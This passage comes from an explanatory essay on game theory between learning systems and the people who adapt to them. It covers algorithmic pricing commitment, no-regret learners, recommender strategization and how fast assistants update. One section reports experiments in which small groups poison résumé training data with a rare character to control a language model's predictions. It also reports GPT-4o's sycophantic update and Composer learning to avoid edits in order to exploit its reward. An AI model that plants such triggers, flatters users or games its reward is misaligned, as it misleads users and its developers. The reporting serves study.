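where π₁ is its profit and r₂ is the faster firm's best response. The share α plays the same role as the finished share of the reaction, c, in the previous section. In Brown and MacKay's example, each firm has no costs and sells 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price.

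| Share of sales after the reaction, α | Slower firm's price | Faster firm's price | Slower firm's profit | Faster firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.563 |

The slower firm leads. It keeps its price high because it knows that the faster firm would answer a cut with another cut. Both firms earn more than they would at equal speeds, although the follower gains most. (At α = ½, a firm would still give up as much as 8% of its profit to become the slower of two otherwise equally fast firms, a mild case of the contest over who moves slowly.)

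In a version of the model that Brown and MacKay fit to the five retailers, average prices are 5% higher than they would be under simultaneous pricing. Because the model assumes the mechanism, this figure indicates how much unequal speed could matter but is not further evidence that it does.

### Committing to a rule instead of a price

The faster firm in this model has no reason to do anything but best respond, because it chooses its rule afresh whenever the slower firm sets a price. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, instead let it keep the same algorithm while the slower firm changes its price many times. The algorithm consists of a starting price and a rule for responding to each price the slower firm might set. The slower firm knows the rule but cares only about its profit in the current period. This short-term focus rules out ordinary collusion, in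 which each firm avoids undercutting the other because it fears losing future profits.

In their example, a firm sells 1 − ¾ × its own price + ½ × its rival's price, so its best response is to charge (2 + rival's price)/3. Joint profit is highest when both firms charge 2 and each earns a profit of 1.

| Fast firm's reply within the period | Fast firm's commitment to its algorithm | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
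|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | Full | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant | None | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Instant | Full | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the fast firm's rule is to charge 1.93 if the slow firm charges 2.15, and to best respond to any other price. If the fast firm's price stayed at 1.93 regardless, the slow firm would cut its own to 1.31 and earn 1.29. Under the rule, however, the fast firm would immediately respond to that cut by dropping its price to 1.10, and the slow firm would earn only 0.75. The slow firm's best cut is to 1.14, the price it would choose as an ordinary leader. That earns it 0.76, the same as charging 2.15, so it gains nothing by cutting.

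The fast firm needs commitment to leave a compliant rival alone, but not to carry out the punishment, because undercutting is already its best response. Once the slow firm charges 2.15, the fast firm could raise its profit from 1.21 to about 1.4 by dropping its price to 1.38. If the slow firm expected that, it would go back to charging 1.14, and the fast firm would be a follower again. Pricing software provides some of this commitment, since firms reprogram it much less often than it changes prices.

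The fast firm leads even though it moves second in every period. The slow firm still takes the fast firm's reaction into account, as a leader would, but the fast firm has chosen that reaction to suit itself.

The slow firm doesn't even have to know that the rule exists. Brown and MacKay also consider a slow firm that sees only its own prices and profits and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raised its profit. In the example, the fast firm's best simple rule is to charge 12/13 of the slow firm's price. Suppose the slow firm raises its price from 1.00 to 1.10. If the fast firm's price stayed at 0.92, the slow firm's profit would fall from 0.71 to 0.70. But the fast firm raises its price to 1.02, so the slow firm's profit rises to 0.75. The slow firm therefore keeps raising its price until it reaches 1.73, with the fast firm at 1.60.

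This slow firm measures the total effect of its actions, as the participants in Chasnov and colleagues' experiment did. Measuring that effect was enough for the participants to lead a naive machine, but it protects much less against an opponent that has designed its reaction to steer whoever measures it.

The allergy-drug data can't show whether retailers do this, because a fast firm charges less than its slower rivals both when it only follows and when it has full commitment. Competition also weakens the effect. With ten slower rivals, prices under the strongest version of the strategy are 18% above the simultaneous level, whereas in the two-firm example they are roughly double that level.

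If both firms can commit to pricing rules, the theory narrows down the possible prices much less. In their earlier paper, Brown and MacKay prove that simple linear rules can support almost any pair of prices, including the pair that maximizes joint profit. They also describe two Amazon sellers who each set their price as a multiple of the other's, which drove the price of a book about flies to nearly $24 million.

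### A fast learner that commits to a retraining rule

A fast learner in the numerical example can use the same strategy. If it just retrains, the population leads with a shift of 0.492, and the learner's loss is 0.097. The learner can instead commit to a weight of 1.04 if people shift by 0.31, and to ordinary retraining if they shift by any other amount. People's loss is about −0.275 whether they shift by 0.31 or 0.492, so they have no reason to refuse, and a slightly better offer would make them prefer to accept. If they shift by 0.31, the learner's loss falls to 0.053.

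As in the pricing example, the learner must not exploit people who comply. At a shift of 0.31, ordinary retraining would lower the weight to 0.91 and the learner's loss to 0.044. People who foresaw this would return to a shift of 0.492. The learner therefore has to commit to giving the feature more weight than the current data justify.

A harsher threat would work even better. If the learner could commit to a weight of 1 when nobody shifts and 0 after any shift, people would not shift, and the learner's loss would be zero. But carrying out the threat after a tiny shift would mean ignoring an almost perfect feature, at a loss of 0.5, and people may doubt that a learner would do that.

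*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies this kind of commitment in general. A leader who commits to an algorithm that can respond to everything that has happened so far can often do much better than one who commits to a single action. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, if the leader commits to cooperate, the other player does best to defect. Over many rounds, the leader can commit to cooperate until the other player defects and to defect from then on, which makes cooperation worthwhile for both. But the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. The paper also describes a pricing game in which no algorithm that starts without this knowledge can match the best commitment.

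### Leading through patience

A side that plans ahead can lead even if both sides move equally often and neither announces a rule. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a repeated game between an optimiser, which plans for the whole game, and a player that follows a no-regret rule. They prove that the optimiser can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, the payoff it would get by leading, whichever no-regret rule the other player uses.

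To lead, the optimiser only has to act, in effect, like a slow player by repeating its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the other player has a single best response. Each round in which that player chooses anything else adds a fixed amount to its regret, so a no-regret player can do so in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the no-regret player has no action that it could always replace with something at least as good.

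The optimiser can sometimes do better than that by changing its behaviour at the right time. In the following game from Deng and colleagues, each cell lists the optimiser's payoff and then the no-regret player's.

| Optimiser's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like the other player to choose Right while it plays Bottom, but no fixed strategy achieves this for a positive average payoff. If the optimiser plays Bottom more than half the time, the other player's best response is Middle. If it plays Bottom less often, no column gives the optimiser more than 0 on average. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

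Now suppose the no-regret player always picks the action with the best total payoff so far, as many popular algorithms approximately do. Over 1,000 rounds, the optimiser plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. In the first half, the no-regret player settles on Left. After the switch, Left's total soon falls below zero, but Middle's total starts at −500 and doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. In between, Right has the best total, at 0, so the no-regret player picks it. The optimiser earns 2 in nearly every round of the second half, or about 1 per round overall.

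The losing player updates after every round, so it isn't slow in the usual sense. But it gives old rounds as much weight as new ones, like a provider that retrains every hour on every message it has ever received. It also has almost no regret, because playing any single action in all 1,000 rounds wouldn't have done noticeably better.

A stricter standard, *no swap regret*, rules this out. It compares each action a player used with every alternative over those same rounds. Here Middle would have earned about 500 more in the rounds when the player chose Right. The optimiser can still lead a player without swap regret, but Deng and colleagues prove that it can't get more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. This protection may take a long time to have much effect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the optimiser's advantage shrinks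 very slowly.

Faster adaptation doesn't provide the same protection. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes a game between an optimiser and a learner that adjusts its strategy by gradient steps. Whenever the learner is about to settle on an action, the optimiser switches its own. This keeps the learner permanently in transition, and the optimiser earns more than its Stackelberg value.

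These optimisers all know the other player's payoffs, and a long memory makes that player easier for them to exploit. An optimiser that has to discover the payoffs by experiment may instead find a player with a long memory harder to lead. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites earlier results showing that learning to lead a player that forgets slowly can take exponentially many rounds.

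Patience can raise prices too. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a seller that deploys a no-regret pricing algorithm and a second seller that then maximises its own profit. Prices end up near the monopoly level, even if the second seller's prices never respond to the first's. Brown and MacKay's fast firm, by contrast, relies on its threat to undercut.

### How patient people can mislead a learner

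In the numerical example, patient people can distort the learner's experiments. When they best responded, the learner's loss was 0.178 at a weight of 0.73 and 0.147 at a weight of 0.63, so it lowered the weight.

Suppose people shift by only 0.5 when the learner tries a weight of 0.73. They would prefer a shift of 0.73, so holding back leaves them 0.026 worse off in that epoch. But the learner's loss at the higher weight is then only 0.103, which favors raising the weight. If the learner then stays at 0.73 instead of 0.63, people gain 0.068 in every later epoch.

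The delay that Haghtalab and colleagues proposed, described earlier, makes this sacrifice less attractive. If people value each epoch at 90% of the one before, the sacrifice is no longer worthwhile once the learner waits 31 epochs before acting on what it saw. The learner can then see from its experiments how people really react, which it needs to know to lead.

During the delay, the learner can deploy a different model every round, provided it chooses each using only old data. It can also collect feedback in batches. Haghtalab and colleagues show that any method that works with batches can be converted into one with a delay as long as the batch, with at most twice the regret. For a seller learning what price to charge, the delay adds a roughly fixed amount to total regret instead of multiplying it, so its effect per round shrinks over time.

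### What if the follower is just as patient?

Delay works because people discount the future more than the learner does. If both are equally patient, the learner loses as much by waiting as they do. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a result for this case called the No Learning Theorem. A seller repeatedly makes offers to one buyer, whose valuation is fixed but private. If the buyer is fully strategic and patient, no policy that adjusts prices to the buyer's behaviour can earn more than charging the best single-round price every time.

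The paper then shows that pricing is unusual. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a leader can benefit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. A leader that benefits from learning may still earn less than one that knew the follower's type from the start.

Random games may also be a poor guide to strategic classification. In a random game, some types probably gain by revealing themselves, because their interests happen to coincide with the leader's. A buyer, however, always wants the seller to think the product is worth less to them. Loan applicants and spammers seem closer to the buyer, since an applicant always wants to look more creditworthy.

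Albert and colleagues' leader must also commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Otherwise, the follower has reason to fear the *ratchet effect*, in which good performance now leads to harder targets later. A factory that expects this, for example, will produce less than it could.

### Speed, horizon and commitment

How often a side can move, how far ahead it looks and what it can commit to can have very different effects, though they are often treated as one advantage. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 example, commitment without speed helps the rival more than the firm that commits. With full commitment, the fast firm earns more than its share of collusive profit only if its reply is in force for more than about half of each period. A marketplace that wanted to maximise its sellers' joint profit would give one seller full commitment and a reply that is in force for about 80% of each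 period. If it cared only about the seller without the algorithm, it would give the other seller commitment but only a modest speed advantage.

The slow firm's horizon matters less in this model, because the same outcome remains an equilibrium even if the slow firm cares about future profits, although other equilibria become possible. In Deng and colleagues' games, the outcome depends on the horizon because both players move equally often and the optimiser makes no commitment.

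Zrnic and colleagues' conclusion that the slower side can lead therefore depends on how the faster side uses its speed. It holds for a provider that just retrains on the latest data. A provider that keeps to a published policy on manipulation may be able to lead however often it retrains. A system trained for long-run results may also be able to lead, which matters for AI assistants.

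## Can many separate people lead a model?

Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as one player, which lets people hold back together. Real loan applicants and spammers choose separately.

To see what difference this makes, let n people in the numerical example each choose their own shift μᵢ, unrelated to their true feature. The learner's loss then depends on the average squared shift, S, and its best weight is θ = 1/(1 + S). If one person shifts slightly more, S rises at the rate 2μᵢ/n, so the weight falls at the rate 2μᵢθ²/n. Each person minimises ½μᵢ² − μᵢθ and takes this fall into account. When everyone ends up with the same shift, the condition is

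μ − θ + (2/n)μ²θ² = 0.

The last term, the reaction term, is divided by n because each person's behaviour makes up only 1/n of what the learner reacts to.

| Number of people, n | Shift μ | Weight θ | Learner's loss | Each person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.805 | 0.097 | −0.275 |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.755 | 0.123 | −0.268 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.699 | 0.151 | −0.243 |
| 100 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.158 | −0.234 |
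| Very large | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.159 | −0.233 |

With one person, the result is the population-led outcome, and with very many it is the Nash point. Two people keep 83% of what a single leader would gain over the Nash point, ten keep 25%, and a hundred keep about 3%. The learner also does worse as the number of people grows.

Suppose a million people somehow agree to shift by only 0.492, and one of them breaks the agreement by shifting by 0.805. That person's loss falls from −0.275 to −0.324. When a whole population did this, the next retraining erased the gain, but one person's extra shift lowers the weight by less than a millionth. The other people's losses rise by about 0.13 in total, more than twice what the one person gains, but each person's share is too small to notice.

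Uncoordinated people in a large population drift to the Nash point however slowly they move. Moving slowly gives the learner time to react fully, but it barely reacts to one person's change. Someone who patiently measured that reaction would correctly find it close to zero, and would then behave just like a naive person.

### Drivers who log off together

Some ride-hailing drivers coordinate to raise fares. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) used interviews and forum data to study how Uber drivers respond to algorithmic management, including by gaming the system. In one tactic, drivers in an area switch off their apps together, the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, and the drivers log back in to collect the higher fares. In a 2017 announcement of related research by the same pair and Ola Henfridsson, the University of Warwick quoted a forum post that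 read "Guys stay logged off until surge." Another driver warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that the company already knew, because this happened every week.

Zrnic and colleagues cite these log-offs as an example of a population that leads. But a driver who stays online while others log off may get both the higher fare and the first customer. Schröder, Storch and colleagues analyse the temptation to stay online in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), using a game with two drivers and between one and two customers on average. The fare is a base fare plus a surge fee that grows with the shortage of drivers. The table shows each driver's expected earnings, calculated from their formulas with a base fare of $10.

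| Average customers | Largest surge fee | Both stay on | Only one logs off (driver who stays on / logs off) | Both log off | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $5 | $6 | $10.83 / $2.17 | $9 | Both stay on |
| 1.2 | $10 | $6 | $11.67 / $2.33 | $12 | Both on, or both off |
| 1.8 | $10 | $9 | $14.44 / $11.56 | $18 | Both log off |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drivers would earn more by logging off together, but each earns more by staying on whatever the other does. In the second row, a driver earns more by logging off only if the other does too, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to do it. In the third, customers are so plentiful that each driver earns more by logging off whatever the other does. Logging off becomes less attractive if high fares drive customers away.

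Schröder and colleagues also examined fares on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National Airport near Washington, where reports had confirmed coordinated log-offs, fares surged repeatedly in the evening, but the passenger capacity of arriving planes showed no matching pattern. Fares surged similarly in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and several other places, although price data alone can't prove that drivers caused the surges.

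The log-offs are good evidence that people can anticipate an algorithm's reaction and provoke it together. They are weaker evidence for the population-led outcome, because the drivers profit by ending the log-off as soon as it has worked. The drivers also need the algorithm to be slow enough that they can accept a customer before the fare falls again. Uber also responded to the reports by capping the surge fee, so it didn't remain a passive follower.

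### How many people does it take?

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that agree on how to alter their own data before a firm trains on it, where α is the group's share of the population. In the main case, the group wants to plant a signal, which means getting the classifier to give a chosen label to any input that contains a particular feature, such as an unusual character in a résumé. Members add the character to their résumés and, if they can, change the label to the chosen one.

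A small group can succeed because the classifier has little other evidence about what the character means. If the classifier is optimal for its training data, the success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ,

where ξ is the probability that the signal occurs in ordinary data, and Δ, which is at most 1, limits how strongly ordinary data containing it favour another label. Suppose one ordinary résumé in 1,000 contains the character and Δ is 1. A group that makes up 1% of the population then succeeds at least 90% of the time. If only one résumé in 100,000 contains it, 0.01% of the population is enough.

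Hardt and colleagues tested this on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each freelancer had, and kept the rest for testing. The simulated group inserted a rare dash every 20 words. After training, the researchers added the dash to every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted the group's chosen skill. They varied the group size and other settings across more than 2,000 training runs.

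When members could change both text and labels, the group reliably controlled the prediction with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, and only in résumés already labeled with the chosen skill, they needed about 10% of those résumés, which was 1% to 5% of the whole data set, depending on the skill. Even then, they could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but not reliably make it the top one.

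Longer training made the model easier to control. This fits the theory of leading, because a leader can rely more on a follower that comes closer to its best response. But the firm in these experiments trains on whatever it receives and never looks for the dash. If a real platform noticed the dash, it could delete it before the next round of training.

The group also succeeds by using a feature that almost nobody else uses. In the numerical example, everyone shares a single weight, and moving a shared weight usually takes more people. Hardt and colleagues show that when the training loss is convex, the group's data must cancel the pull of everyone else's data at the model the group wants. If ordinary data pull away from that model with strength 1 and each member's data can pull back with strength 9, the group needs a tenth of the population.

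### Free riders, mistakes and rival groups

A group also needs people to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, a member gets the benefit of the group's success, S(α), minus a cost c, while an outsider gets a share γ of that benefit for free. Joining is worthwhile if S(α) is above c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and γ is 0.6, the group needs a subsidy until its success exceeds 0.5, after which it sustains itself.

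The numerical example is less favourable, because outsiders gain more than members. Suppose half of a large population chooses a shift together, and everyone else chooses alone. The members shift by 0.555, the outsiders shift by 0.711, and the learner sets its weight at 0.711. Members have a loss of −0.241 and outsiders a loss of −0.253, compared with −0.233 for everyone at the Nash point. The group makes everyone better off, but each member would do better still by leaving. A planted character has less of this problem, because it helps only people who know to use it.

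Members also have to follow instructions accurately. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong places. In some settings, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the population and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The larger group had more members following the instructions correctly, 0.3% of the population against 0.225%, so the mistakes themselves reduced the group's success.

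Two groups can also interfere with each other unintentionally. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups planted different characters to get different labels. Each succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but success could fall to about 25% when both acted. This was probably because the software that converts text into units for the model treated the two rare characters as the same one. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With a pair of more common characters, the second group sometimes helped the first.

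Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the theory to any number of groups. Take four equal groups that together make up 40% of the population:

- If they plant the same signal for the same label, they count as one group of 40%.
- If they plant unrelated signals, each counts only as a group of 10%.
- If they plant the same signal for different labels, none has any guarantee of success, except in unusual cases where ordinary data already favour its label.

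Battiloro and colleagues calculated lower bounds on the success rates of four groups of comparable size. The bounds averaged 0.97 when the groups wanted the same label and close to zero when each wanted a different one, though a group without a guarantee may still succeed. They also compared the bounds with the success of groups facing classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data. The bounds held in every test with one common type of classifier and in 58 of 60 with another.

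They also point out that removing an association is harder than planting one, because the group has to outweigh all the ordinary data that support it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers groups facing a firm that trains its model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Battiloro and colleagues report that this kind of training can make collective action less successful.

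### Do people train their recommenders?

Recommendation systems are a special case, because much of what a system learns about a user's tastes comes from that user. For this part of the model, n is close to 1, so a user has a reason to anticipate how the system will react, without coordinating with anyone. Someone might enjoy a song but not "like" it, to avoid getting dozens of similar ones.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do this. The researchers recruited 750 people to use a music player built for the study and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told a random half to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and told the others only that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told a random third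 of all participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no such information.

People who expected recommendations used the like and dislike buttons 3.6 more times per session on average. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and listened to each song for less time. Cen and colleagues suggest that these people gave up some immediate enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

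People's beliefs about the algorithm also affected their behavior. Those told that it focused on likes and dislikes used the buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those told that it focused on listening time. Some of this difference could come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But people told about listening time used the buttons 3.0 fewer times than people given no information, even though their instructions never mentioned the buttons.

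Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that information about the algorithm had a larger effect on people who were going to receive recommendations. One might expect such a difference if people were tailoring their behaviour to get better recommendations. Expecting recommendations may have made people give more feedback in general, perhaps because they already believed that likes matter most.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described deliberately shaping their recommendations on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept several accounts. The percentage is rough because Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its classifications varied considerably between sessions. The participants were also not a representative sample.

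The experiment gives good evidence that people anticipate, but it can't show whether they reach a population-led outcome. The player chose songs at random during the sessions, so no algorithm reacted to people's behavior and they couldn't learn which tactics worked. In Chasnov and colleagues' experiment, the machine did react, and people approached the outcome in which they led. But users of a real platform get a much less clear signal and have to guess what the platform measures. A user who avoids liking a song gains little if the platform mostly counts listening time and the user plays the song to the end.

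## How fast do AI assistants and people's preferences change?

AI assistants and the people who use them both change at several speeds. Developers first train a *base model* to predict large amounts of text. They then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that score well. Later they can replace the base model, repeat the post-training or train continuously on users' feedback. A memory feature can also adapt the answers to each user. People can reword a request in seconds, but their routines and opinions may take much longer to change.

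### How often does the default model change?

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list the default models for free ChatGPT users. GPT-5.2 arrived on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 on 3 March 2026, GPT-5.5 on 5 May, GPT-5.6 in the week of 6 August and GPT-6 on 8 October. The gaps range from about 63 to 93 days and average 75. The notes don't show which of these models had a new base model, so base models may change less often.

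In between, OpenAI adjusted the default model's style five times. For example, an update 13 days after GPT-5.3 became the default cut down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Counting these adjustments, the default assistant changed every 33 days on average. Paying users can delay some changes, because OpenAI generally keeps an old model available for 90 days after releasing its successor.

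These dates show how often the assistant changes, not how often it changes in reaction to people. Some updates clearly are reactions. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its reasoning model spends on a response because it had observed that users prefer faster answers. But the release of a model that is better at mathematics may have little to do with what users did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

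Developers can also react much faster than their usual release schedule suggests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that went wrong in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the last added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

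By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the faulty update was fully withdrawn roughly five days after its first release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

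OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). The learner in the numerical example makes a similar mistake if it measures its loss before people have adjusted to a new weight.

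OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company also withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

### Training on live feedback

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains some of its models several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. Under this rule, a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*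 (2025) dates the resulting model to 12 September 2025.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. At that rate, Composer could have 360 versions in the 75 days that a default ChatGPT model typically lasts.

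However, a new version every five hours may not fully adapt to users' feedback, because the feedback is noisy and Cursor needs large batches of it to make progress. In a comparison with users, the live training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

The training can also respond to flaws in the reward instead of to what people want. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Because the model got no penalty for code it hadn't written, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward.

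How quickly people respond also limits this kind of training. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as models take on longer tasks, because users may return only every few hours or less often.

GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for edit suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant, but tests them internally and with users before choosing one to release. As with the lazy learners described earlier, people can react only to the versions they use.

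### Memory

A memory feature can change an assistant's answers without any retraining. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains that Claude, the company's assistant, saves information during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account in the next conversation. In June 2026, OpenAI began introducing a version of ChatGPT's memory that also updates automatically.

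Retraining changes the model for everyone, but memory can adapt the assistant to one person whose behaviour would barely affect the next model. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

### How quickly do people's words and habits change?

People can pick up an assistant's vocabulary within minutes. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated tasks before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything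 about the chatbot's choice of words.

Words take much longer to spread through a population. In a later version of their paper, which covers the period up to April 2026, Yakura and colleagues also analysed unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes. They estimated how common a word would have been without ChatGPT by using other words whose use had changed in a similar way before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve", which early ChatGPT models used especially often, was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after the release.

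Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in the last six months of the data. By then many people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. Either change could explain the fall, but the podcast data can't separate their effects. Other words ChatGPT often uses, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common.

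There is less evidence on how quickly people change the way they prompt an assistant. In Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment, people changed how they used the buttons within a five-minute session after learning what the algorithm would count. This shows that people can adjust within minutes, but not how long they take to form or drop a habit.

Reliance on a chatbot also develops over longer periods than a single session. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised study of daily use. Participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people (regression coefficient −0.02 for each). The study also found higher emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper,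 measured dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5, so these effects are small.

The four-week study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain the changes in loneliness and socialising. Anecdotal evidence suggests that people's attachment to an assistant can outlast the model. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that users had become strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebelled when it changed.

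### Opinions move quickly and mostly move back

A single conversation can change an opinion considerably. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and skilled human persuaders argue for UK policy positions. In the first study, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those after a neutral chat.

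In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again. Among these people, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the loss probably happens early. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on UK adults remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would have remained after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 14%. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the effect fades much more slowly than the rest.

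Neither study shows what happens when someone talks to a persuasive assistant every week. Small lasting effects could add up, or later conversations could have less influence.

The following table brings the measured speeds together.

| What changes | Measured speed or effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's default model | Every 63 to 93 days | Releases from December 2025 to October 2026 |
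| ChatGPT's default model or its style | Every 33 days on average | Releases and style updates in the same period |
| A faulty model update | Withdrawn after about 5 days | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| A model trained on live feedback | Every 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, as often as every 5 hours for Composer | Cursor's accounts of its training |
| An assistant's memory of one user | By the next conversation | Anthropic's description of Claude |
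| One person's choice of words | 58% used the chatbot's word, 23% the alternative | 496 people, after a 3-minute break |
| Use of "delve" in science podcasts | 44% above the expected level after 13 to 18 months, later 15% below | Podcasts up to April 2026 |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Small increase over 4 weeks | Randomised study without a chatbot-free group |
| Opinions on policy | 12.9 points after one conversation, 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | 2,782 people surveyed again |
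| Deeper values | No comparable measurement | None of these studies measured them |

### Has behaviour changed, or have preferences?

In the numerical example, people change their shift whenever the learner changes its weight, even though their preferences (the loss R) stay the same. A change in how people use an assistant is therefore weak evidence that their preferences have changed.

Cursor's new Tab model, for example, made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 in the same amount of work and accept about 30. The acceptance rate rose only because the model showed fewer suggestions that programmers didn't want.

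Researchers can look for a change in preferences by measuring people when the assistant is no longer present. After the game, Yakura and colleagues asked participants to choose between the two synonyms. Participants chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, which suggests that their preference had shifted, at least briefly.

Opinions are harder to interpret, because people can change their minds about a policy without changing what they want from it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. Someone who comes to believe that a policy will reduce crime may start to support it while caring about crime as much as before.

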